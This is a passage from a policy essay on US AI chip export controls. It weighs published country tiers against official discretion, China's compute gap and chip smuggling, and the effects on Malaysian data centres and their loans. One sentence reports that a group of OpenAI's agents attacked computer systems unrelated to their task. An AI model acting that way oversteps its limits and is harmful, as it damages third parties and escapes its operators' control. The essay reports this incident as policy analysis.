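The timing of the November rule raises a similar doubt. The administration issued it on 16 November, just as Trump set off to meet Xi Jinping. According to *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, Trump often makes threats over technology before such meetings, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was under growing pressure to strengthen the controls on advanced chips for China. The meeting, the pressure on Lutnick, or both could have decided the date.

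### Published tiers or official discretion

Published tiers ought to be more predictable. Under the Diffusion Rule, a company could look up its country and calculate how many chips it might receive in 2027. Since then, companies have had to keep track of a change for China in January, a draft issued and withdrawn in March, guidance in May, an exemption for the Emirates in July and a new rule in November. The November rule took effect three days after BIS released it, when Indonesia's government was still reviewing its effects, according to CNA's *US AI chip export curbs* (2026). Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, expected further legislation from Congress.

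But tiers are predictable only while a government keeps them. The Biden administration published limits covering three years, and the next administration abandoned them four months later. A data centre takes years to plan and build, so under either system an investor has to consider what the next president might do.

One advantage of discretion is flexibility. The Diffusion Rule put about 150 countries in its middle group to deal with a risk that was probably concentrated in far fewer. Officials have since singled out five, and companies in most of the others can now buy chips with no licence or cap. Officials can also react quickly to new smuggling routes, and they can reward a government that improves its controls, as they arguably did with the Emirates. The Diffusion Rule had no published way into the top group. Smugglers can use any published list, whether it names five countries or 150,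 to find a country with better terms and move there.

Favouritism is the most serious problem with discretion. The tiers had this problem too, since they favoured American cloud companies and BIS never explained why Poland was in the middle group. But Poland could at least see which group it was in and complain. American law generally keeps the details of licence applications confidential, so a Malaysian company that BIS refuses can't easily find out whether an Emirati or American rival got better terms for the same security.

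Discretion also makes it matter more who decides. The November rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, told Stan that they knew of no earlier BIS rule written this way. Senior officials may have a wider view of security than export control specialists, but they also have more competing interests to weigh against it. The president may have private interests as well. The Straits Times reported in November that Trump's stake in Nvidia had been worth as much as $62 million. That doesn't show that the stake affected any decision, but outsiders can't rule it out when the reasons are secret.

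Officials could keep much of the flexibility and leave less room for favours if they published their criteria and explained each country's grade. They would then have to say what Singapore needs to do to get off the list. They would lose some bargaining power, because a government that has met every published condition has little reason to offer an investment as well.

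## The security argument for restricting chips by trust

Supporters of restricting chips by trust are mainly concerned with security. They argue that a hostile government could do grave harm with frontier AI but would need a great deal of computing power to build it, and that the United States and its partners can control the supply of that computing power. Some chips still reach rivals through third countries, so officials have to judge which countries and companies are likely to pass them on. Most supporters accept that controls can only delay a determined rival, but they think the delay justifies the controls.

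The argument depends on all of these steps. If a rival could build frontier AI with few chips, for example, it would matter little how well officials judged a buyer in Malaysia.

### Harm by states and harm by small groups

BIS has cited weapons and cyber threats. In January 2025, the White House also warned of mass surveillance and said that countries of concern were already misusing AI, including American AI. The evidence on cyberattacks has grown since then. Amodei considers Anthropic's 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview proof that AI models are now strategically important to nations, because it showed that they could disrupt banks and critical infrastructure.

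Some of this harm requires very few chips. The research group Epoch AI tracks AI's progress, and its *Open-weight models* includes an October 2026 report on GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model. The model used security fixes that users had not yet received to produce working attacks on a popular web browser for roughly $1,000 each.

Chip licences would do almost nothing to stop a criminal group from doing the same. The compressed version of Kimi K3 fits on 18 H100s, far below BIS's threshold of about 760 for remote access. At most, the controls could delay a Chinese developer from publishing a stronger model. Safeguards inside models, decisions about which weights to publish and faster software updates offer much more protection against small groups.

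The case for controlling chips is far stronger against rival states than against terrorists or criminals, because states can use computing power on a much larger scale. A state could run many thousands of copies of a model at once to search foreign networks for weaknesses, analyse intelligence or design weapons. Parrack (2026) adds in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that a country with more computing power can run more AI researchers and experiments, and put more AI workers into its economy and, if necessary, its military.

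American policy has shifted in the same direction. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, officials and advisers worried in 2021 and 2022 about the misuse of advanced AI in general, then focused on China as an authoritarian state that might reach the most powerful systems first. Restricting chips suits that concern better, but it means officials can't fairly justify limits on a Malaysian data centre by citing the fear of a lone terrorist.

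People disagree about how dangerous a Chinese lead would be. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes a belief among strategists that the first country to build artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, will dominate for a century. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". It is unclear how far ahead a country would have to be to dominate, at what and for how long. A slightly better model also wouldn't guarantee victory in a war, which depends on factories, energy and alliances too.

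*Recursive Self-Denial*, a note by the research firm Rhodium Group dated 2 December 2026, traces much of this disagreement to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI. A lead of a few months could matter a great deal if models that build their successors without human help would give the leading country a decisive advantage, but it matters little if the effects come gradually. Rhodium thinks such models are not yet possible but may be close.

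### How far China is behind in chips

There is good evidence that the United States and its partners can hold back the supply of new chips. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia. Anthropic cites an analysis that puts Huawei at 4% of Nvidia's computing power in 2026 and 2% in 2027, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment*.

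A shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip, greatly limits how much computing power Huawei can produce. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2028, and to get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Together these make a 99-fold gap, so Huawei would produce about 1% of Nvidia's computing power. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory, it would reach only about 11%.

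Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia shows what the company can build with the chips it has. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated its size from satellite images. They identified the cooling units on and around each building, calculated how much heat the units could remove, and used that to estimate how much power the computers inside could use. Four buildings had enough cooling for AI, with a combined capacity of 286 megawatts, and three of them were already running.

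Cottier and Bye then used Huawei's sales over time to estimate which chips were in the three buildings. They estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs. A 910C has about 76% of the computing power of an H100, so the site is equivalent to roughly 81,000 H100s. Their 90% confidence interval is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000.

Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much computing power as Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that Horinger will grow to the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028.

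One site doesn't represent a whole country, although Cottier and Bye found only two others in China that probably match or slightly exceed it. According to their sales figures, Huawei had sold about 907,000 910C chips by March 2026. Together, these would equal about 690,000 H100s, or about 60% of Colossus 2 alone.

### Why Chinese models are only months behind

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding the day when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score on an index of many tests. On 3 December 2026 the best open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points, a score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights in November, and by this method it grows by one day each day until someone publishes a better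 open model.

The true gap is probably longer than three months, since Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in 2026 on its own index. *How far behind are open models?* looked at 17 tests and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private questions, which developers couldn't prepare for. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in late November that Chinese models could slip up to nine months behind. All of these estimates put the lag at months, even though one side has many times the computing power of the other.

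The two gaps can coexist because a developer needs enough chips for one good training run, not as many as its rivals have. If Horinger's chips ran at 40% of their peak, they could train the hypothetical trillion-parameter model described earlier in about six weeks. Colossus 2 would need about three days. The American company could use the rest of the six weeks for experiments, a larger model or more customers, but the Chinese company would still have its model.

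Chinese developers also get more from each chip. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, they have had to make up for scarce computing power with better algorithms and engineering. As followers, they can also see which approaches worked and avoid those that failed.

A quicker way to catch up is distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The training requires chips, but far fewer than developing the same abilities independently. The Decoder reports that Anthropic gives two reasons why Chinese models remain close: distillation and access to American chips, which Chinese developers smuggle in or rent abroad.

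Chip controls can't stop distillation, which weakens the argument for them in one way. Only the company that runs the stronger model can stop it, by watching for suspicious customers. But a developer that relies on copying will find it hard to overtake the model it copies. So the small gap between models is poor evidence that chips don't matter, though it shows that a large lead in chips doesn't produce an equally large lead in models.

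The lead in chips may matter more in future. According to Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), closed developers could pull clearly ahead in one area, perhaps by training directly on feedback from their users. Serving more users takes more chips. The article also predicts that the long-term outcome will depend more on economics than on technical ability, since developers need revenue to pay for the next model.

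### Chips that reach China anyway

The evidence that chips reach China through other countries is strong, but the amounts are uncertain. Nanos and colleagues, analysts at a firm that sells data on the chip industry, estimate that restricted Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China this way. A server with eight H100s uses about 10 kilowatts, so 1.5 gigawatts could run over a million H100s. On that estimate, diversion has given China about as much computing power as Colossus 2 has, and more than Huawei's 910Cs sold by March provide in total.

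Part of their evidence comes from public trade statistics. China records where imported goods were made, while Taiwan records where it ships its exports, so a Taiwanese-made server that travels through Malaysia is listed as an import from Taiwan in China's figures but as an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's. The category also includes ordinary servers, so the analysts use high average prices to identify shipments with AI chips. They find at least $11 billion worth for 2026. The inference is reasonable but rough, and the figure would leave out undeclared smuggled goods.

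Enforcement became stricter on November 23, 2026, when the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities to the Entity List. Rhodium mentions reports that the department had delayed Megaspeed's listing for months. A listing doesn't bring back chips already in China, and the people behind a listed company can start another. Fear of penalties may keep more chips out of China than the list does. Nanos and colleagues cite a report that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries.

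It is harder to show that officials can predict where chips will leak. The new listings are only weak evidence that they can. The listings fit the November rule, since four of the five countries it added are in Southeast Asia, but the same government chose both the countries and the companies. If officials searched mainly in Southeast Asia, most of the smugglers they found would be there.

Nanos and colleagues also believe that the largest source of diverted chips is re-export from the United States, the most trusted country of all. This doesn't make an American buyer riskier than a Malaysian one, because the United States has far more chips and could lose more of them even if a smaller share went missing. A proper test of officials' judgement would require knowing what share of the chips sent to each country goes missing.

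The leak of chips from the United States is still a serious problem for judging trust by country, because a licence requirement for Thailand can't stop chips from leaving Texas. Nanos and colleagues add that Chinese companies may legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. Checks on individual buyers, wherever they are, would deal with both problems better than a list of countries.

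### Looser and tighter controls up to 2030

Rhodium estimated how American policy could change the gap in computing power. It compared the computing power installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese companies, under two scenarios:

- **Looser controls.** Trump takes a transactional approach, and Chinese companies rent American computing power through the large American cloud companies.
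- **Tighter controls.** The administration and Congress enforce the limits on remote access and smuggling, and withdraw the licences for H200 sales to China.

In both scenarios, the result for 2030 depends on how quickly China can expand its own chip production. The figures in the table are multiples, so 7 means the United States has seven times as much as China.

| Policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese production stays weak | 2030, if Chinese production grows strongly |
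|---|---|---|---|
| Looser controls | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Tighter controls | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Tighter controls increase the American lead most if Chinese chip production stays weak. In that case, they make the lead more than three times as large in 2030, compared with about 1.7 times as large if Chinese production grows strongly.

These are scenarios, not forecasts. Rhodium considers a muddled path between them most likely, because fear of Chinese retaliation and changing influence in the White House keep Washington from committing to either. It also thinks a coherent policy of either kind must first stop smuggling and unregulated remote access. The comparison leaves out the chips that American companies run abroad, and other counts differ. Parrack, for example, puts the American advantage at about nine to one.

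The H200 licences could greatly increase China's computing power. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* calculates that sales at the maximum allowed would raise China's total processing power by more than 250% over its expected 2026 level. With 280,000 H200s, the Chinese developer DeepSeek would match Colossus 2 as it stood in March. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Both calculations assume large sales and are not based on what Nvidia has shipped.

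### Slowing down without being overtaken

Many people who fear AI want its developers to slow down, and some see chip controls as a way to make that possible. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models, partly because AI had begun to speed up its own development and partly because a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger if developers spent that time making the models safer.

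A rival that didn't slow down could use the same year or two to overtake. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rules out a complete stop, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He recommends that the United States coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

Suppose American developers are three months ahead of Chinese developers and halve their pace for a year. They make six months' worth of progress at the old rate, which puts them nine months beyond where the Chinese developers started. If the Chinese developers don't slow down, they make 12 months' worth and finish three months ahead. The Americans would keep a lead only if the Chinese developers slowed to below three-quarters of their former pace.

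Nobody knows whether chip controls would slow Chinese developers that much. The example may overstate the problem, since American companies have unreleased models and Chinese developers would have less to copy if American progress slowed. Parrack concludes that the United States can probably slow down without losing its real advantage, which is in computing power rather than a few months of research. That conclusion depends on the controls working, and Parrack lists their failure among the main objections.

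China also needs a reason to cooperate. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that Beijing will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that Washington should be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual agreement. But such a threat works only if Washington would ease the pressure in return for a deal, and a government that wants to keep its lead whatever China does cannot offer that.

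Bauschard questions whether the United States would still control the AI it had built if that AI became powerful enough to outweigh armies and industries. In that case, an American lead would protect nobody unless developers used the time it gave them well. Commercial interests also affect both sides of this debate, because chip controls hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors and chip sales to China bring Nvidia revenue.

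### Self-reliance and lost influence

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and others argue that tighter controls push China to make its own chips sooner, and that the United States would have more power over a China that depended on American chips. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* accepts that the controls bought time but says they also promoted an independent Chinese industry. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that by October 2025, Chinese chips were running popular models and starting to train new ones.

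The controls have surely helped Huawei find customers, since Chinese companies that can't buy Nvidia's best chips have to buy something else. But China already wanted its own chip industry. Beijing set up a national investment fund for chips in 2014, eight years before the first AI chip controls, and Rhodium describes Beijing as trying to do without American chips to become self-reliant. If Beijing limits purchases of American chips even when they are for sale, Washington can't gain much power by offering to sell them.

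The objection also applies much more to controls on chips than to controls on the equipment and memory needed to make them. A ban on Nvidia's chips gives Huawei customers, but a ban on advanced manufacturing equipment makes it harder for Huawei to supply them. Somala and Bye think export controls limit the most important ways Huawei could expand. A government that feared Chinese self-reliance could therefore sell chips and still withhold the equipment. But Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable high-bandwidth memory to shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028, as Chinese production grows despite the controls.

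Critics of the Diffusion Rule also feared that it would push countries towards Chinese suppliers, but so far China has had few chips to offer them. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reported in September that Huawei had postponed global sales of its AI chips. The delay gives the United States some time, but buyers that felt badly treated in 2026 may turn to Huawei once it has chips to spare.

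Chip sales also do not guarantee influence over what people run on the chips. Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American chips and cloud services also help Chinese models spread. For example, a company in Jakarta can buy Nvidia's hardware and use it to run Kimi, a Chinese model.

Suppose Huang is right about self-reliance, and tighter controls would cause Chinese chip production to grow strongly while looser ones would leave it weak. By Rhodium's figures, the United States would then have five times China's computing power in 2030 under either policy. Tighter controls would give it a larger lead in 2027, at 12 times instead of seven, but by 2030 China would have a chip industry that Washington couldn't cut off. Tighter controls would therefore be better for the United States if the most dangerous advances come in the next two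 or three years, but not if they take ten.

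## Whether trust assessments restrict development

Critics of granting chips by trust often object that it holds back development in the countries that get worse terms. They may mean any of three things by development:

- **Building frontier models.** A country's companies train systems as capable as the best in the world.
- **Using AI across an economy.** Hospitals, schools, farms and businesses use AI models, whoever trained them.
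- **Economic development at large.** People become richer, healthier and better educated. A data centre can contribute to this as an industry, through construction work, taxes and electricity sales, even if nobody nearby uses its chips.

A restriction can greatly reduce investment in a country while barely affecting its access to AI services or its ability to build frontier models. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, is the future customer of a large data centre at the port of Pecém in north-eastern Brazil. *Financiamento bilionário de data center do TikTok no CE atrasa* (Ximenes, 2026) reports ByteDance's statement that the site will support TikTok only in markets outside the United States, Europe, China and Brazil, and will not be used to train AI. If the site never opened, Brazil would lose a big investment, but Brazilians would not lose any AI service or a chance to build a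 frontier model.

A limit binds only if it stops people from doing something they otherwise would. A cap of 50,000 chips doesn't bind in a country whose companies want only 3,000, or want 100,000 but can pay for only 3,000.

### Training a model under the 2025 limits

The AI Diffusion Rule's limits never took effect, but we can calculate what they would have allowed. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. At 40% of that speed for 90 days, one chip performs:

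10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 3.1 × 10²¹ operations

The table shows this figure multiplied by the rule's main limits. It also shows how many 1,000-token answers the same chips could produce each day with the hypothetical trillion-parameter model described earlier, and how much power their servers would need, excluding cooling.

| H100s | Who could have had them | Operations in 90 days | Answers a day | Power |
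|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 | A small buyer, each year | 5 × 10²⁴ | 29 million | 2 megawatts |
| 50,000 | All of a country's unapproved companies together | 1.6 × 10²⁶ | 860 million | 63 megawatts |
| 320,000 | One approved company in one country, by 2027 | 10²⁷ | 5.5 billion | 400 megawatts |

Epoch AI estimates that training took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations for OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and about 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4 (2025). Developers generally don't publish this figure for newer models, but the capacity of Colossus 2 gives a rough idea of how large a training run in late 2026 could be. With the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s, it could perform roughly 3.5 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days.

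By these figures, 50,000 chips could have trained a model with eight times the computing used for GPT-4, but a third of that used for Grok 4. This would have required using all the chips in one cluster to train one model, and several buyers would probably have divided them. An approved company with 320,000 chips could have doubled Grok 4's total in 2027, but its computing capacity would still have been less than a third of what Colossus 2 already had in 2026. The limits would therefore have stopped almost any company in the middle group from building a frontier model at home, as BIS intended.

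A company could still have built a useful model with far less. DeepSeek reported that the training run for its V3 model took about 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 chips in 2024. V3 came close to the best American models of the time. In 90 days, 1,700 chips provide nearly 3.7 million chip-hours, so even a small buyer could have completed a run that size. But DeepSeek's figure leaves out its earlier experiments, and a buyer without its engineers would probably have needed many more attempts.

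Few of the roughly 150 countries in the middle group had companies that could afford to attempt a frontier model. The cap would have mattered most to the Gulf states and perhaps India. The United States Studies Centre notes that a key reason for applying the rule worldwide was worry about Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which have plenty of capital and energy. Supporters feared that leading developers would move their training there, where security might be weaker.

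### Serving a population with the same chips

The limits look much more generous for using AI. With the national cap of 50,000 chips, Kenya could have given each of its roughly 57 million people about 15 answers a day. The cap was the same for every country, so India, with more than 1.4 billion people, would have had about 0.6 answers per person per day. India would have needed approved companies or foreign cloud services to provide much more.

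These figures are rough. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, which reduces the computing needed for each answer. But demand peaks during the day, and a data centre that can handle the busiest hour has idle chips at night.

AI agents could change these estimates more than either. An agent that uses a million tokens on a long programming task needs as much computing as 1,000 of the answers in the table. Kenya's 50,000 chips could complete about 860,000 such tasks a day, or one for every 66 people. A limit that leaves plenty of computing for chatbots could therefore restrict businesses once many of them rely on agents.

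A country can also use AI that runs on chips abroad. Neither the 2025 rule nor the November 2026 one would stop a Malaysian clinic from using American models over the internet. But a bank or ministry may want its data to stay in the country, and local companies may want to adapt models on their own hardware. Local chips matter more to them than to a casual chatbot user.

### Money, electricity and skills

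Cost and electricity supply would often have limited chip purchases before the caps did. At about $30,000 each, 50,000 H100s would cost $1.5 billion, excluding buildings and networks. Kenya's economy produces roughly $130 billion a year. The servers would also draw power equal to about 2.6% of the country's peak demand of around 2,400 megawatts. That may be manageable, but 320,000 chips would need the equivalent of a sixth of peak demand, and cooling would add more.

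Skills and internet access also matter. The ITU estimated that 2.2 billion people were offline in 2025, and more chips in their countries would do little for them until they were online. In an experiment described in 2023, Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave Kenyan business owners an AI adviser based on GPT-4. On average it made no clear difference to their results, but businesses that were already doing well improved and struggling ones did worse. Newer models may give better advice, but the experiment suggests that access alone doesn't guarantee a benefit.

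Governments don't always plan for these other limits. Liu and Turobov examined 117 policy and regulatory documents and found that about a third of the AI supply chain's 137 elements did not appear in any of them. They report that policies tend to focus on finished products and investment but omit the materials, services and networking equipment that make those products usable. A country with unlimited access to chips could still lack other parts of the supply chain.

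Chips are also scarce, regardless of export rules. BIS made H200 sales to China conditional on leaving enough factory capacity for American customers, which suggests that capacity is limited. A shortage can make licences matter more, because a seller with too few chips may prefer customers who don't need one.

Chip restrictions are therefore most likely to hold back countries that already have money, electricity and customers. They may hardly affect many of the poorest countries today, though they could later if those countries overcome the other obstacles.

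### Company objections and licence delays

According to the United States Studies Centre, the American companies Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle warned that the 2025 rule would make it harder for them to compete abroad, and Jeffrey Kessler of BIS later called it "divorced from commercial reality". Such objections, and the public comments BIS received, can show what companies expected to lose and which requirements they found unworkable. But the companies had a commercial interest in selling more chips and never had to comply with the rule, so their objections can't establish how much development it would have prevented.

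Licence delays provide firmer but limited evidence that trust assessments restrict development. The United States Studies Centre found that BIS took an average of 38 days to process an application in 2023, its longest average up to then. A company that spends two years building a data centre could easily absorb a 38-day delay if it applied early.

But the average covers all kinds of goods, and an application for thousands of AI chips probably takes longer than one for a machine tool. It also leaves out companies that never applied because they expected a refusal. BIS has taken on much more work since 2023, so the average is a poor predictor of how long a Malaysian company will wait in 2027.

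BIS has required licences for chip exports to the Gulf states since 2023, longer than for any other countries that wanted very large numbers of chips. Microsoft disclosed in November 2025 that its licences from the Biden administration had let it accumulate the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the Emirates, or about 6,800 H100s. The A100 is an older Nvidia chip with about a third of the H100's arithmetic performance. In September 2025 the Trump administration licensed another 60,400 A100 equivalents, or about 19,000 H100s.

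Licensing didn't keep the Emirates from getting advanced chips, but the supply grew sharply after they reached a political agreement with Washington. G42 waited about six months after that agreement for permission to buy its own. It is hard to know how many chips either company would have installed without licensing, because both also had to build the data centres and secure the power. The Emirates are a poor guide to what would happen in Kenya or Peru, whose governments can't offer Washington investments on the same scale.

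### Malaysia's boom before the November rule

Malaysia shows how quickly the industry can grow when local buyers don't need a licence. It has attracted nearly $100 billion in data-centre investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). In the first nine months of 2026, the government approved data-centre and cloud investments worth RM123.5 billion (about $30 billion), or 35.2% of all approved investment (Mustaffa, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, 2026).

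The boom makes it likely that a licence requirement could reduce investment, since there is a lot to lose. But approved projects don't always open. Malaysia's investment minister put the maximum electricity demand of the country's 117 data centres at about 23,500 megawatts. In recent years, peak demand on the grid of Peninsular Malaysia, where most Malaysians live, has been just over 20,000 megawatts. The data centres couldn't all run at full power without a huge expansion of the electricity supply.

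A former manager of a Malaysian data-centre project told Mustaffa that up to half of the signed future capacity in Southeast Asia "may not happen" because of the new American rules. The former manager also said that operators may sign contracts for more electricity than they need, to secure the price before demand grows. If so, some of that capacity might never have opened even without the rules.

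The boom is also weak evidence of how many Malaysians use AI. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, estimates from known owners and tenants that 32% of the data-centre capacity operating in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has links to China. The share would be 63% if every unknown tenant were Chinese. In Malaysia and Thailand the share is above 45%. The range is wide because operators disclose little about their customers, but even the lower figure means that a good deal of the region's computing power has been serving Chinese companies and their users.

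### Loans since November 2026

The November rule's clearest early effect has been on lending. In Asia, a few banks often arrange a loan for a data centre and sell parts of it to other banks. Several of these deals stalled within weeks of the rule. The table combines reports from Ximenes, from AsiaOne's *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* (2026) and from CFi.CN's *美AI芯片新规重挫亚洲数据中心融资 数百亿贷款骤停* (2026).

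| Borrower or project | Amount sought or agreed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge Data Centres, Southeast Asia | $6.6 billion | Checks on the loan postponed |
| Zankore, Indonesia | Up to $3.1 billion | Sale of parts of the loan stalled; nothing drawn |
| Pecém, Brazil | $1.2 billion | Lenders missed their November target |
| PaleBlueDot, South Korean site | About $600 million | Lenders asked whether it needs a licence |
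| Aolani, Singapore | $480 million | Banks asked further questions |
| Digital Halo, Southeast Asia | $372 million | One bank withdrew |
| Data centre in Thailand | $300 million | One fund withdrew |

The six Asian deals total about $11.5 billion. For comparison, borrowers in the Asia-Pacific region raised $36.9 billion for data centres from January to 2 December 2026, 45% more than in 2025, according to AsiaOne. They raised most of that money before BIS issued the rule, so the figure shows that lenders were keen on the industry until then but doesn't prove that the rule is harmless.

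Faisal (2026), in *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans*, wrote on 29 November that loans had stalled but nobody had reported a cancelled deal. In Brazil, the local developer Omnia is still building at Pecém. ByteDance might qualify for an exemption for chips of the kind social networks use, although Machado da Costa (2026), in *Exceção dos EUA não garante chips para data center do TikTok*, cautions that this doesn't guarantee the chips. ByteDance was considering a second phase of the project only a few weeks before the delay, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly weighs expanding its Brazil data center project* (2026).

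Most of the affected borrowers depend on Chinese customers, so the loans are mainly evidence about investment, the third kind of development. Zankore, which the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison is developing with Nokia and Nvidia, may be different. Its lenders want to know whether it can legally import the chips and use them in Indonesia. If a licence refusal or a long delay stopped Zankore, Indonesian companies could lose a local supplier of computing power, which would affect the use of AI more directly.

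Some of the caution has other causes. Investors were already asking whether Malaysian data centres would earn enough to repay their loans, according to The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026). EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026) reports that shares in one Malaysian company, MN Holdings, fell by as much as 19% on 17 November. The rule probably triggered the fall, given the timing, but share prices reflect investors' fears, which may include earlier doubts about the company.

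More useful evidence should arrive in 2027. Garcia Herrero suggests watching chip rental prices, Malaysia's server imports, licence approvals and cancelled leases. If American cloud companies take over the space that Chinese tenants leave, Malaysia would keep most of the buildings and electricity sales. Local businesses might benefit for a while if operators with idle servers cut their prices, unless the lost income bankrupts those operators first.

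### Uncertainty and compliance costs

An investor may hesitate even if a licence is likely. Suppose a company must spend $500 million on land, power and buildings before its chips arrive, and would lose most of that money if BIS refused the licence. A 10% chance of refusal then means an expected loss of up to $50 million. If clearer guidance might arrive in six months, waiting may be cheaper than building now.

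That guidance was still missing when the rule took effect. Malaysia asked Washington to explain the licensing requirements and the rules for serving third parties, according to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026). Ang (2026) reports in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* that the Asia-Pacific head of Digital Realty, an American data-centre company, pointed out that the rule was still interim.

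Lenders have responded by putting more of the risk on borrowers. Manoj Purush, a lawyer in Singapore, told Reuters in the report carried by AsiaOne that banks may require proof of a licence before a company can draw money for chips. Operators may also ask customers to say who will use the computing power and to report changes of ownership. An operator that loses its main customer could still have to pay for reserved electricity, construction and interest.

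Large companies can absorb such costs more easily. If lawyers, audits and record-keeping cost $2 million a year, a company with 1,700 chips pays nearly $1,200 per chip, while one with 320,000 pays about $6. The actual cost would rise somewhat with company size, but even a small company needs a lawyer who understands American export law.

The November rule's exemption for American companies gives them a more direct advantage. A hospital in Kuala Lumpur may notice little difference, because it can buy AI services from an American cloud company that still gets its chips. A Malaysian cloud company that wants to serve the same hospital has to wait for a licence. The restriction may therefore affect who sells AI services in Malaysia more than how many people use them. Malaysia would lose some profits and technical experience, and its businesses might pay more if they had fewer suppliers.

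### Chinese chips and open-weight models

Buyers who can't get American chips could try Chinese ones instead. Garcia Herrero puts the performance of Huawei's Ascend 950DT and Cambricon's Siyuan 590 at 55% to 75% below the H100's. A buyer would need about two to four times as many of these chips for the same work, and more electricity and space. But the gap depends on the measure. Cottier and Bye put the computing power of Huawei's older 910C at about 76% of the H100's. Software is another obstacle, because much of the world's AI code was written for Nvidia's chips.

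For now, supply matters more than performance, because Huawei has postponed its global sales. Buyers may also worry about breaking American law. According to the United States Studies Centre, BIS warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's AI chips "anywhere in the world" would violate US export controls. It softened this to a warning about risk after China objected. A Malaysian bank that depends on American suppliers might still avoid the chips.

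Open-weight models are a better substitute for some purposes. A university in Nairobi can download a Chinese model and adapt it to Swahili without training a frontier model. A compressed copy of Kimi K3 fits on 18 H100s, so a buyer with 1,700 chips could run 94 copies, each serving many people. Open models make the restriction on building frontier models much less harmful to a country that mainly wants to use AI, but that country still needs chips to run them and depends on foreign companies to keep publishing new ones.

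### Whether approval speeds up large purchases

Defenders of trust assessments reply that approval can help a country get chips faster. In January 2025 the White House promised that companies with universal status could "expand rapidly" because the status would apply worldwide and long term. It also said that exempting small orders from licensing would improve on the existing system.

The reply is right for countries where buyers already needed a licence for every large order. If an Emirati company had placed five orders one after another in 2023, the reviews would have taken 190 days at the average of 38 days each. A single approval could have replaced all five. The reply is wrong for Malaysia, Brazil and Kenya, where most companies could buy the same chips without a licence in early 2025. For them, even a quick approval would have been an extra step, and BIS had set no deadline for deciding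 on national status.

Approval would help Malaysia more now than before November, because banks are asking borrowers to prove that they can get their chips. A company with lasting approval could prove this once for all its purchases, and might then borrow more cheaply than a rival that needs a licence for each order. Some of this benefit would only undo harm caused by the licence requirement, but an approved company could also reassure lenders who worry that BIS will tighten the rules again.

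The Emirates are the closest thing to a real test. The July 2026 exemption removed the delay for approved companies there, but it came about 14 months after the agreement with Trump. A company in Nairobi could not count on its government reaching a similar agreement, no matter how good the company's security was.

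## Sovereignty: three different claims

Governments appeal to sovereignty both when they object to American chip rules and when they ask for an equal seat in world bodies. The word covers at least three claims:

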